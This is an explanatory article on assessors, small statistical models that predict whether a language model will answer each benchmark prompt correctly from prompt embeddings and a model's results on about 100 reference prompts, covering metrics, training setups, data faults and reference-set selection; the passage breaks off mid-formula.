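# Predicting a language model's benchmark results from a few reference prompts

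## What an assessor predicts and from what

An assessor is a small statistical model that estimates the probability that a given language model will answer a given prompt correctly, without running the language model on that prompt. Developers usually measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts (exam questions, arithmetic problems, legal cases) with a way of grading each answer. A benchmark score is typically the share of prompts that a model gets right, whereas an assessor makes a separate prediction for each prompt.

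One reason to build an assessor is that testing language models is repetitive. Every new version has to answer thousands of prompts, and someone has to grade the answers, although earlier models have already answered most of the same questions. Some providers also retire old versions when they release new ones, as Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) point out in *100 instances is all you need*, so a company whose product uses one version must switch and test again. A single answer is also no longer always cheap. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on multi-step tasks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. An assessor learns from the records of such tests.

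### The result matrix

The graded answers fit into a table with one row per language model and one column per prompt, holding 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the result matrix. Here is an invented miniature, with question marks where no answer exists:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? |
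| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |

Models A, B and C are past models whose graded answers are on record. Model D is the new model whose results we want to predict.

Real matrices can be very large. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyses one with 1,348 language models and 5,761 prompts, nearly 7.8 million cells, from a single collection of hard reasoning tasks. One leaderboard ran all the models on the same prompts, so this matrix has far fewer gaps than records pooled from many places. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a repository of such pooled records, which come from leaderboards, papers and test logs and include answers to individual prompts where contributors have them. When Helm, Ghosh and colleagues examined the repository for *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026),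 only 15% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had any results, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

### A missing cell and an empty column

People use "predicting benchmark results" for two rather different tasks, and the miniature contains both.

Suppose an assessor is predicting whether Model D will answer Prompt 3 correctly. Three past models have answered this prompt, all correctly, and D did as well as the best of them on Prompts 1 and 2. D will probably succeed, and the assessor can predict this without knowing the content of Prompt 3. Every past model failed Prompt 4, so D will probably fail it too. The assessor is filling in a missing cell in a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt, and most of the information comes from the other models' answers in the same column.

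Predicting Model D's result on Prompt 5 is an example of predicting an empty column. No model has answered Prompt 5, so there is no record of how hard it is. D's row suggests that the model is fairly capable, which helps a little but would help equally with any other prompt. Only its text sets Prompt 5 apart. If it asks for the product of two long numbers, and Prompt 4 did too, D will probably fail.

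Whether a method can predict an empty column depends on where it gets the difficulty of a prompt. Item response theory, a family of models that explain each answer by the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty, normally estimates difficulty from answers to the same question, so it can fill missing cells but can't predict an empty column. Pacchiardi and colleagues make this point about tinyBenchmarks, a method of this family, and add that past models' answers to a prompt are useful only if someone can grade them, which requires knowing the right answer. Matrix completion, which extrapolates from the pattern of filled cells, can't predict an empty column either. Learning a question's difficulty from its text avoids this limit, as Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) note in their survey of earlier work in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*. An assessor does something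 close to this. It takes numbers computed from the prompt's text as input, so it can predict results for Prompt 5. It can also predict results for Prompt 3, though it uses the answers in that column only indirectly.

Helm and colleagues distinguish "query-efficient evaluation", where the new model has answered a few of a benchmark's prompts, from "score completion", where it has answered none of them. Score completion uses other models' scores on the benchmark to fill in a missing cell in a table whose columns are whole benchmarks. The term can be confused with predicting an empty column, where no model has a score. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) works on the same kind of table, revealing between one and fifteen of a model's benchmark scores and predicting the rest.

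For an established benchmark, the columns are already full, so an assessor competes with methods that use them directly, and its ability to handle unseen prompts gives it no advantage. Every column is empty for a newly published benchmark and for the prompts that a product's future users will type, and the users' prompts also have no answer key.

### Specific and generic assessors

The term "assessor" comes from *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022), which defines it as a conditional probability estimator trained on test data. An assessor, written $\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$, estimates the probability of a result $r$ given a profile $\pi$ of the AI system and a description $\mu$ of the problem it faces. Here the assessor is a separate model trained on the language model's test results. Unlike training a model on its own test set, this is legitimate,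 provided that the assessor is evaluated on prompts it has not trained on.

A specific assessor learns from one language model's results and works only for that model. It doesn't need a profile, so its prediction has the form $h(f(p))$, where $p$ is the prompt, $f(p)$ are the prompt features and $h$ is the trained predictor. Prompt features, known in the literature as "intrinsic" features, are numbers computed from the prompt's text alone. They can be as crude as word frequencies, but more often they are an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

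A generic assessor $h(g(m), f(p))$ learns from many language models at once and takes a description $g(m)$ of the model $m$ as a further input. It can therefore make predictions for a model that did not exist when the assessor was trained. The hard part is deciding what to put in $g(m)$.

One early approach was to describe each model by technical facts. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) trained a single assessor on the records of 26 language models, four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 Google models. They described each model by its identity, its architecture and its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, a rough measure of size). This approach depends on developers publishing such facts, which they mostly don't do for proprietary models, and the facts that are available follow no common standard. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore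 described models by their behaviour instead. They choose a small fixed set of prompts, the reference set, and run every new model on it. The resulting list of correct and wrong answers, called the model's reference results, serves as $g(m)$. If Prompts 1 and 2 of the miniature form the reference set, then Model D's description is (1, 1) and Model C's is (0, 0).

The main experiments used 100 reference prompts. Training a specific assessor for one model on the collection of 22 reasoning datasets required that model's results on 26,270 prompts. With this extra information, the specific assessor was the better predictor each time the test prompts came from the same mix of datasets as the training prompts, though generally by a small margin.

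A target prompt is in distribution if it comes from the same mix of datasets as the training prompts, and out of distribution if it comes from datasets left out of training. A prompt can be in distribution even if its column is empty. In the in-distribution tests of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the assessor had not been trained on the test prompts, but it had been trained on thousands of others from the same datasets. For one out-of-distribution test, they withheld all the arithmetic datasets and then asked for predictions on arithmetic. Predictions were generally worse in such tests, and even the specific assessors did poorly on some of them. A specific assessor is trained on its model's answers to thousands of prompts, so a lack of information about the model cannot explain the poor predictions. Either the embeddings don't capture what makes an unfamiliar kind of prompt hard, or success on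 such prompts follows no pattern that carries over from the training prompts.

### Predicting before the model sees the prompt

Assessors of this kind are anticipative, meaning they make their prediction before the language model processes the prompt. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, contrast them with reactive predictors, such as content filters and verifiers, which examine an answer after the model has given it. Judging an answer is easier when one can see it, but by then the model's owner has already paid for the run.

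Using a model's own confidence also requires running the model. Language models assign probabilities to the words they produce, and the probability of an answer can serve as the model's estimate that the answer is right. *Reject Before You Run* compared GPT-3's estimates with an assessor's predictions on data wrangling, which means reformatting dates, email addresses and similar strings. GPT-3's own probabilities were somewhat better predictors, so on that evidence the argument for the assessor was that it came close without running GPT-3.

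One can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell their future successes from their failures better than chance. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same for tasks in a computer terminal, where models saw only the task description before estimating. On one of its two benchmarks, the average stated chance of success exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, and by 38 for the worst, Qwen3.5-9B. The model makes its estimate before attempting the task, but it still has to process the prompt. The estimate also rests on what one model has learned about itself, whereas a generic assessor can draw on the records of many models.

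*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, bars assessors from using the language model's answers, partly so that the model cannot manipulate them. It does allow them to use the model's internal activity while it processes the prompt, which requires partly running the model. The paper's baseline assessors use only the prompt's text, as do the assessors used for prediction from reference prompts.

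### AUC, the Brier score and calibration

An assessor outputs probabilities, while the record holds only successes and failures, so checking one takes some care. Suppose a model answers four prompts, two correctly and two wrongly, and three predictors gave these probabilities of success beforehand:

| Outcome | Constant | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Success | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
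| Failure | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Failure | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| **AUC** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Brier score** | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.175 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Two successes and two failures make four pairs. The wide predictor orders three of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. In the fourth pair, it gives the success 0.60 and the failure 0.70. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

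The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. For the wide predictor it is (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.175. Always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of all prompts given a 70% chance of success should succeed. Checking this properly takes many prompts at each probability level, so four prompts are too few to show whether the wide predictor is calibrated. The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated here because half the prompts succeed, but it can't distinguish one prompt from another. The narrow predictor, an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, separates successes from failures perfectly, so its AUC is 1. But it is poorly calibrated, because all the prompts it rates at 51% succeed and all those it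 rates at 49% fail.

The obvious way to estimate a benchmark score with an assessor is to average its predictions, so their values matter as well as their order. If a model answers 90% of prompts correctly, and the narrow predictor gives 0.51 for each of those prompts and 0.49 for the rest, its average is 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.49, or about 51%. That estimate is 39 points too low, even though the predictor orders the prompts perfectly.

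The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor sorting of successes from failures, and statisticians can split it into a part for each, called calibration and refinement. In *Reject Before You Run*, the assessor's Brier score was 0.135, worse than the 0.110 for GPT-3's own probabilities. Calibration accounted for 0.019 of that 0.025 gap. The AUCs were close, at 0.916 for the assessor and 0.929 for GPT-3, so the assessor sorted prompts nearly as well as GPT-3 did and scored worse mainly because its probabilities were less well calibrated.

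Brier scores do not compare well across language models, though, because they depend on how often the model succeeds. If a model nearly always fails, an assessor can get a low Brier score by predicting failure nearly every time. For a small Google model that got about 5% of the prompts right, the same assessor had a Brier score of 0.022 but an AUC of only 0.636. For the largest GPT-3, which was right about 69% of the time, the Brier score was 0.125 and the AUC 0.917. A Brier score of zero is also not always possible. If a model's success on a prompt is random, with probability 0.7, even a predictor that knows this probability exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

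## Training the assessor and applying it to a new model

Pacchiardi and colleagues build a generic assessor before they use the new model. They collect past models' graded answers, split the prompts and the models into groups, and pick a reference set. They then join each past model's reference results to each prompt's features and fit a classifier to the resulting rows.

### The graded answers

To be graded correct, an output must match the expected answer exactly on some tasks, but only has to contain it on others. Grades also vary somewhat by chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable next word, but a little randomness remained.

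The study uses two collections. The first, HELM-Lite, is a reduced version of HELM, Stanford's broad set of language model tests, and its public records include results on individual prompts. The study uses its results for 30 models from 11 makers on 4,285 prompts from six of its ten datasets. The prompts cover common sense, school and competition mathematics, medical exams, legal classification and five subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

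Many benchmarks put a few worked examples before each question, and the choice of examples can change the model's answer. The older HELM repeated its tests with three random choices of examples. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), the reduced version uses only one, which increases the variance of individual results but should leave overall scores stable. That works well for a leaderboard but less well for an assessor, which learns from the individual results.

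Pacchiardi and colleagues assembled the other collection, KindsOfReasoning, from 22 existing datasets with 37,529 prompts in total. They ran 14 OpenAI models on it, from text-ada-001 to a January 2024 version of GPT-4. To save money, they limited the number of prompts from several large datasets, but they kept all 15,023 arithmetic prompts because these are short and cheap to run. Arithmetic makes up 40% of the collection as a result, so it heavily affects any average over all the prompts.

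OpenAI withdrew the older models in January 2024, shortly after the experiments, so nobody can now fill in any missing results for them or test them on new prompts.

### Splitting the prompts and the models

The assessor has to work for new prompts and new models, so the study splits both into training, validation and test sets. It trains the classifier on the training models' grades on the training prompts. It then uses the validation models' grades on the validation prompts to choose between versions of the assessor, and tests the chosen version on the test models' grades on the test prompts. The assessor also needs every model's results on the reference prompts, which come from the training prompts.

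| | KindsOfReasoning | HELM-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | 8: five older "text" models and three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18, from nine makers |
| Validation models | 2: text-davinci-003 and a fourth GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4: Falcon-40B, a GPT-4, Luminous Extended, Command Light |
| Test models | 4: all the GPT-4 versions | 8: four from Anthropic, four from Meta |

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose test models as different as possible from the others. In KindsOfReasoning the test models are a newer generation, and in HELM-Lite they come from two companies with no models in the other groups. This makes prediction harder. A GPT-4 version, for example, probably gets more of the reference prompts right than any training model did, so the classifier has to extrapolate. Predicting a minor update is easier for a company that already has results for the previous version. Pacchiardi and colleagues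 made only one split per collection, so their results rest on four test models in one collection and eight in the other.

They split the prompts in several ways. One split per collection is random and therefore in distribution. The others withhold whole datasets for testing:

| Collection | Test prompts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KindsOfReasoning | Random | 21,016 | 5,254 | 11,259 |
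| | Arithmetic | 18,069 | 4,517 | 14,943 |
| | Causal reasoning | 20,705 | 5,176 | 11,648 |
| | Logical, spatial, analogical and similar reasoning | 21,273 | 5,318 | 10,938 |
| | World knowledge, common sense | 23,238 | 5,810 | 8,481 |
| HELM-Lite | Random | 2,400 | 600 | 1,285 |
| | Mathematics | 2,378 | 595 | 1,312 |
| | Legal classification | 2,182 | 546 | 1,557 |
| | Common sense, medicine, the rest of MMLU | 2,295 | 574 | 1,416 |

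In the out-of-distribution splits, the validation prompts still come from the same datasets as the training prompts. The authors suggest this may be why their assessor sometimes overfitted, and that drawing validation prompts from a third group of datasets might prevent this.

### From reference results to a training row

The reference set consists of 100 training prompts, picked at random or by more elaborate methods. Every past model needs a grade on each of them. A full matrix has all these grades, but records pooled from many places may include few prompts that all the models have answered.

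A reference prompt on which all the training models got the same result is useless for training, because its entry is the same in every row. Such prompts are common. In the records behind *LLM Router* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for each question, 24% of the questions were answered correctly by every frontier model in the pool and 14% by none.

Each pair of a training model and a training prompt gives one row of data, which joins the model's 100 reference results $g(m)$ with the prompt's features $f(p)$. In the study, the prompt features were either the first 1,024 numbers of the prompt's OpenAI embedding, which makes a row of 1,124 numbers, or the 100 cosine similarities between the prompt's embedding and those of the reference prompts, which makes a row of 200. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 1 means exactly the same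 direction.

The last ingredient is the grade to predict, $z_{j,i}$, which is 1 if model $m_j$ answered prompt $p_i$ correctly. A specific assessor for a single model $m_1$ minimises

$$\sum_{p_i \in D^{\text{train}}} \ell\big(h_\varphi(f(p_i)),\, z_{1,i}\big)$$

Here $D^{\text{train}}$ is the set of training prompts, $h_\varphi$ is the classifier with adjustable numbers $\varphi$, and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the distance between prediction and grade. Training means searching for the $\varphi$ that makes the sum smallest. The generic assessor adds the model's description and a second sum, over the training models $L^{\text{train}}$:

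$$\sum_{m_j \in L^{\text{train}}} \; \sum_{p_i \in D^{\text{train}}} \ell\big(h_\varphi(g(m_j), f(p_i)),\, z_{j,i}\big)$$

For the random split of KindsOfReasoning, this is a sum over 8 × 21,016 = 168,128 rows, and for HELM-Lite over 18 × 2,400 = 43,200. These row counts overstate how much the classifier can learn about models. The 168,128 rows contain only eight different lists of reference results, and three well-chosen reference prompts would be enough to tell the eight models apart. A flexible classifier can therefore learn a separate pattern for each model instead of a general relation between reference results and success.

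As written, the double sum includes the reference prompts, since they are training prompts. In those rows the grade to predict is already one of the inputs, so the classifier can learn to copy it, which doesn't help it predict grades on new prompts. These rows make up about 4% of the training data for HELM-Lite and 0.5% for KindsOfReasoning, so leaving them out removes very little data.

### Which loss to minimise

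The formulas leave the choice of $\ell$ open. For grades of 0 and 1, the usual choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the assessor gave the actual outcome. Logistic regression minimises this loss. Another choice is squared error, whose average is the Brier score. If a model's true chance of success on a prompt is $q$, predicting $q$ gives the lowest expected loss under either rule, so the two would lead to the same predictions with unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier.

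With limited data, log loss and squared error can give different results because they penalise confident mistakes differently. If the assessor predicts success with probability 0.7 and the model fails, the log loss is 1.20 and the squared error is 0.49. If the predicted probability is 0.99, the log loss nearly quadruples to 4.61, while the squared error doubles to 0.98. A few wrongly graded answers to easy prompts can therefore distort the assessor more under log loss.

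*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) found that training an assessor on the measure one plans to report is often not the best choice. The assessors in the study predicted the results of small models trained on tables of data, such as bank records and chess endgames, with up to 255 model configurations per dataset. In the ten classification datasets, each small model gave a probability $r$ to the correct class, and the assessor predicted a score computed from $r$.

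One such score is the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, which for two classes equals $4r - 2r^2 - 1$. An assessor can learn it directly, or it can learn the logarithmic score $\ln r$ and convert its predictions afterwards. For example, a predicted logarithmic score of −0.36 means that $r$ is about 0.70, which gives a quadratic score of 0.82. The indirect method ranked cases better than the direct one on eight of the ten datasets, and on nine of the ten when the target was a third measure, the spherical score.

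Their ten regression datasets gave a similar result. An assessor usually predicted squared errors better when it was trained on a measure that levels off for very large errors and its predictions were then converted to squared errors. This is probably because a few extreme cases have huge squared errors, and an assessor trained to minimise squared error gives them far too much weight.

This evidence applies only loosely to language models graded 0 or 1. Such grades have no underlying $r$ to recover, and squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the conversion that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied has no effect. Their result matters more for benchmarks that give partial credit. For 0/1 grades, log loss is a reasonable default even if the final measure is the Brier score, but nobody in this line of work has shown that log loss is better.

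AUC cannot be used as $\ell$, because it depends on how pairs of predictions are ordered and is not a sum over single rows. Pacchiardi and colleagues used it only to compare assessors after training.

### Logistic regression, trees and products

The study tested two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and XGBoost. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and turns the total $t$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The study used versions that penalize large weights. One such penalty, L1, sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are hundreds of features and few models. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

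An invented example with three reference prompts shows how such a prediction works. Suppose that training a logistic regression has produced an intercept of −1, a weight of −0.5 on each similarity, and a weight of 2.5 on each product of a similarity and the matching reference result. Two new models, E and F, have each answered two of the three reference prompts correctly:

| Reference prompt | Similarity to target | E's result | E's product | F's result | F's product |
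|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | 1.2 | | 0.9 | | 0.4 |

For Model E, the total is −1 + 2.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.65, which gives a probability of about 0.66. For Model F, the total is −1 + 2.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.6, which gives a probability of about 0.35. The models have the same score on the reference set, but E solved the prompt that most resembles the target and F did not.

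A second target prompt resembles reference prompt 2, with similarities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The same weights give E a probability of 0.35 and F a probability of 0.76, so F now ranks above E.

A logistic regression without the products could not do this. Its total would be one sum that depends only on the model's reference results plus another that depends only on the target prompt. If E were predicted to do better than F on one prompt, it would be predicted to do better on every prompt, by the same amount in $t$. Such an assessor can represent that one model is stronger than another and that one prompt is harder than another, but not that a model is good at arithmetic and bad at law. Replacing the similarities with embeddings doesn't help, because the two sums remain separate.

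A decision tree can make the effect of similarity depend on the reference result without a column for their product. For example, it can split first on whether the model solved reference prompt 1 and then, only on the branch where it did, on whether the similarity to that prompt exceeds 0.5.

The winning setups in the study fit this account. Logistic regression won on three of the nine prompt splits, all in HELM-Lite, and its features included the products each time. XGBoost won on the other six, including all five in KindsOfReasoning.

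*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) also describes a new model by its correct and wrong answers on a small set of prompts, and uses that description to decide which of several models should receive each query. One possible scoring formula it gives is $g(m)^\top A f(p)$, in the notation used here, where the matrix $A$ holds a weight for every combination of a model feature and a prompt feature. With 100 reference results and 1,024 embedding numbers, $A$ has 102,400 weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues multiply each reference result only by the similarity between its prompt and $p$, which gives 100 products. An assessor that uses only these products is much easier to fit with 8 or 18 past models to learn from.

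### Choosing one setup

Eight ways of picking the reference set, three kinds of features (embeddings, similarities, and similarities with products) and three classifiers give up to 72 combinations, not counting each classifier's settings. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the combinations by AUC for each validation model on the validation prompts.

They didn't simply average these AUCs, because some language models are much harder to predict than others. Suppose two setups have these AUCs for three validation models:

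| | Model V1 | Model V2 | Model V3 | Average AUC | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup 1 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 2/3 |
| Setup 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1/3 |

Setup 2 has the better average only because of one very predictable model. The selection method therefore ranks the setups separately for each validation model, computes how often each setup beats the others, and chooses the one with the highest average win rate. A drawback is that a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.10.

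The choice of validation models is a weaker part of the study. Each of the four in HELM-Lite has a close relative among the training models: Falcon-40B has Falcon-7B, and the GPT-4 version has a later GPT-4. KindsOfReasoning has only two validation models, and one is a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, as are three of the training models. The procedure therefore selects the setup that works best for relatives of the training models, then tests it on unrelated models. For predicting models from new makers, it would be better to reserve all the models from some makers for validation, as the study did for testing.

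### Running the new model

Once the setup is fixed, the new model answers the 100 reference prompts and someone grades the answers, which gives $g(m^{\text{new}})$. For each target prompt, one computes the features $f(p^{\text{new}})$ and evaluates $h(g(m^{\text{new}}), f(p^{\text{new}}))$. Only the reference prompts need an answer key, and they already have one because past models' answers to them are on record.

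The new model should receive the reference prompts with exactly the same instructions, worked examples and output limit as the past models, and its answers should be graded by the same rule. A more lenient grader will change some scores from 0 to 1, so the predictions will tend to be too high.

### Faults in the records

Several faults in the training data can make an assessor worse, or make it look better than it is.

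**Unequal worked examples.** In part of HELM-Lite, some models received more worked examples than others. More examples usually improve a model's results, so an assessor trained on these grades will count the effect of the extra examples as ability. The problem is visible in the stored prompts, whose lengths differ between models. Sometimes a model also does unusually well on one dataset but not on similar ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues dropped the four affected parts, three from the MATH dataset and one from LegalBench.

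**Grades other than 0 and 1.** They also dropped NarrativeQA, NaturalQuestions and a translation dataset, where the grade measures the overlap between the model's text and a reference text. Partial grades are common in published matrices. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench*, which covers seven AI agents on seven machine-learning research tasks, a grade can be negative or exceed 1. The same lab's *MathArena* has 1,734 mathematics problems, and their grading scales vary by problem. Such grades are easy to spot unless the import software has rounded them down, in which case the column is nearly all zeros. One can count grades that pass a threshold as successes, but the assessor's predictions then depend on the threshold.

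A broken run can look like poor performance, because an empty output usually gets a zero, just like a wrong answer. *Every Eval Ever* compared official HELM records with new runs of the same models. On one synthetic reasoning task, the official outputs of the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new runs produced text and scored low but above zero. When a model scores zero on every item in a dataset, counting the empty outputs can confirm that the run was broken.

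If a question appears twice in slightly different words, a random split can put one version in training and the other in the test set. The assessor then seems to predict results on a new prompt, when it was trained on past models' grades on nearly the same one. KindsOfReasoning may contain some of these pairs, because it includes a dataset of causes and effects in two formats and several datasets made of related subtasks. With 56% of the prompts in training and 30% in the test set, the random split would separate about a third of such pairs this way.

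Splitting by prompt identifier protects only against exact repeats across the training and test sets. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues split this way to keep all 255 configurations' results on a case in the same set. Near-duplicates have different identifiers, so they can still end up in both sets. Comparing embeddings can identify each test prompt's closest training prompt. If the assessor does much better on test prompts with a very close match than on the rest, duplicates are probably inflating its score. Giving all variants of a question one identifier before splitting prevents this.

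Two versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the assessor can do well by recognising the model family, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would predict results for a model from a new maker. A large drop in AUC from the validation models to the test models, on the same kind of prompts, is a sign of this problem. Splitting the models by maker or by generation prevents it.

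**One model under different tools or settings.** The same model can get different results depending on how it is tested. People test models through software called a harness, which formats the questions and grades the answers. *Every Eval Ever* cites two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 under one harness and 48.8 under another. An agent's results also depend on the software that lets the model use tools, and the effect of that software varies by model. On a test of reproducing scientific results, replacing one such program with another raised one Claude Opus version's accuracy and lowered another version's, so no fixed correction can repair a matrix that mixes results from the two programs.

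In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a contest in predicting such grades, Stanford AIMS Lab avoids the problem by giving a separate row to each combination of model, harness, harness version and reasoning effort (how much a model may reason before it answers). One model under two harnesses therefore has two rows. *LLM Router* instead kept the settings as equal as possible, running every model at its highest available effort with a limit of 128,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write).

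Older records often lack the information to do either. Across the 31 formats that *Every Eval Ever* collected, on average only 23% of results include the temperature or the output limit. Without these settings, the fault is visible only when two rows with the same name have grades that disagree more than chance would explain. On WikiFact, a set of factual questions, official and repeated runs of the same models gave the same grade about 92% of the time, which is consistent with random variation in the answers. If two rows agree much less often than repeated runs do on the same benchmark, it is safer to treat them as two models.

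## Choosing the reference prompts

An assessor learns about a new model only from its reference results. A good reference set therefore has to separate models from one another, and the differences it reveals have to carry over to other prompts. In this invented example, four past models have answered six candidate prompts, and the last two columns give their shares of correct answers on many other prompts:

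| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | Arithmetic | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 85% | 45% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 75% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35% | 40% |

Every model solved R1 and none solved R2, so neither prompt distinguishes between the models. R3 separates them on arithmetic, where the models that solved it average 87.5% and those that failed it average 37.5%. It separates them much less on law, where the averages are 62.5% and 57.5%, but R5 does separate them there. The same models solved R3 and R4, so including R4 adds only some protection against lucky guesses. R6 also splits the models two against two, but the models that solved it are no better at arithmetic or law than those that failed it.

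A wrong answer key can produce a column like R6. A prompt's discrimination is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with a model's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates this property and finds that many low-discrimination prompts are mislabelled. If weak models solve a candidate prompt and strong models fail it, someone should check the answer key before the prompt goes into the reference set.

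Prompts like R1 and R2 can take up much of a random set. In the model-routing records mentioned earlier, about 38% of questions were of this kind. A much stronger new model might solve R2, but the classifier can't use that result because its training data has no 1 in that column. A person could take several such results as a sign that the new model lies outside the range of the past ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) drops prompts that are uninformative for its panel of models and generates new ones when a model falls outside the panel's range.

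### Six selection methods and a random draw

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested six ways of selecting reference prompts from the training prompts, combining three descriptions of a prompt with two selection procedures. The first description is the prompt's embedding. The second is a list of zeros and ones showing which training models solved the prompt, with 8 entries for KindsOfReasoning and 18 for HELM-Lite. The third is a list of ten numbers, fitted to the same results using item response theory (IRT), that represent what a model needs to solve the prompt.

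One procedure, k-means clustering, sorts the prompts into as many groups as there are reference prompts to choose and takes the prompt closest to the centre of each group. The other, factor analysis, explains the descriptions by a smaller number of hidden factors plus noise. It takes about the same number of prompts from each factor, choosing those with the largest absolute values. To pick 35 prompts with ten factors, for example, it takes four from each of five factors and three from each of the others.

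The study compared these six methods with a single random set, and with the best of 20 random sets. To find the best of 20, one trains an assessor with each set and keeps the set whose assessor predicts best. These were the winners on the validation models and prompts:

| Test prompts withheld | KindsOfReasoning | HELM-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Best of 20 random sets | Clustering on embeddings |
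| Arithmetic or mathematics | Factor analysis on embeddings | Clustering on successes |
| Causal reasoning | Clustering on IRT values | – |
| Logical, spatial and similar reasoning | Random | – |
| Legal classification | – | Random |
| World knowledge, common sense | Random | Clustering on successes (with medicine and the rest of MMLU) |

A single random set won three of the nine splits, more than any other method. On the test models, an assessor with a random set often did about as well as the validation winner, and when they differed, each did better about equally often. But with arithmetic withheld, the random-set assessor had an AUC below 0.4 in at least one case, which is worse than guessing. An unlucky draw may not fully explain this, because the assessor's classifier and features could also differ from the winner's.

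The small number of past models probably explains much of this. Eight models can produce only 256 different columns of successes and failures, so on average 82 of the 21,016 training prompts in the random split of KindsOfReasoning share each possible column. Clustering on successes can't tell prompts with the same column apart, so its choice among them is close to random. It does avoid wasting more than one place on prompts that every model solved, because they all have the same column and fall into the same group.

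### How many prompts

The evidence on how many reference prompts are needed is less clear than the title *100 instances is all you need* suggests. The paper's main text reports that performance on the test set levels off at around 100 prompts, but its appendix describes the underlying experiment differently. On the validation data, AUC roughly peaked at about 30 prompts, although some curves were nearly flat and others fell when the reference set was very large. The out-of-distribution test data showed no clear trend.

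This experiment used only one selection method, clustering on embeddings, and one classifier, XGBoost. A peak at 30 is plausible with 8 or 18 past models, because a few dozen prompts are already enough to tell them apart, and adding more mostly increases the risk of overfitting. With hundreds of past models, a larger set might well help. If the prompts take little compute, one can collect results on 100 and use the validation models to choose how many to keep. Thirty is a reasonable starting point if each prompt is a long multi-step task.

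### Reducing the risk of an unlucky draw

In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) analyse how large the errors from a random set of prompts can be. They use a simpler method, which averages a model's results on a small set of prompts to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. Most random sets give small errors, but a few give much larger ones. Models tend to do well on the same prompts, so a set that happens to contain many of these prompts overstates every model's score.

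The typical size of this common error is

$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

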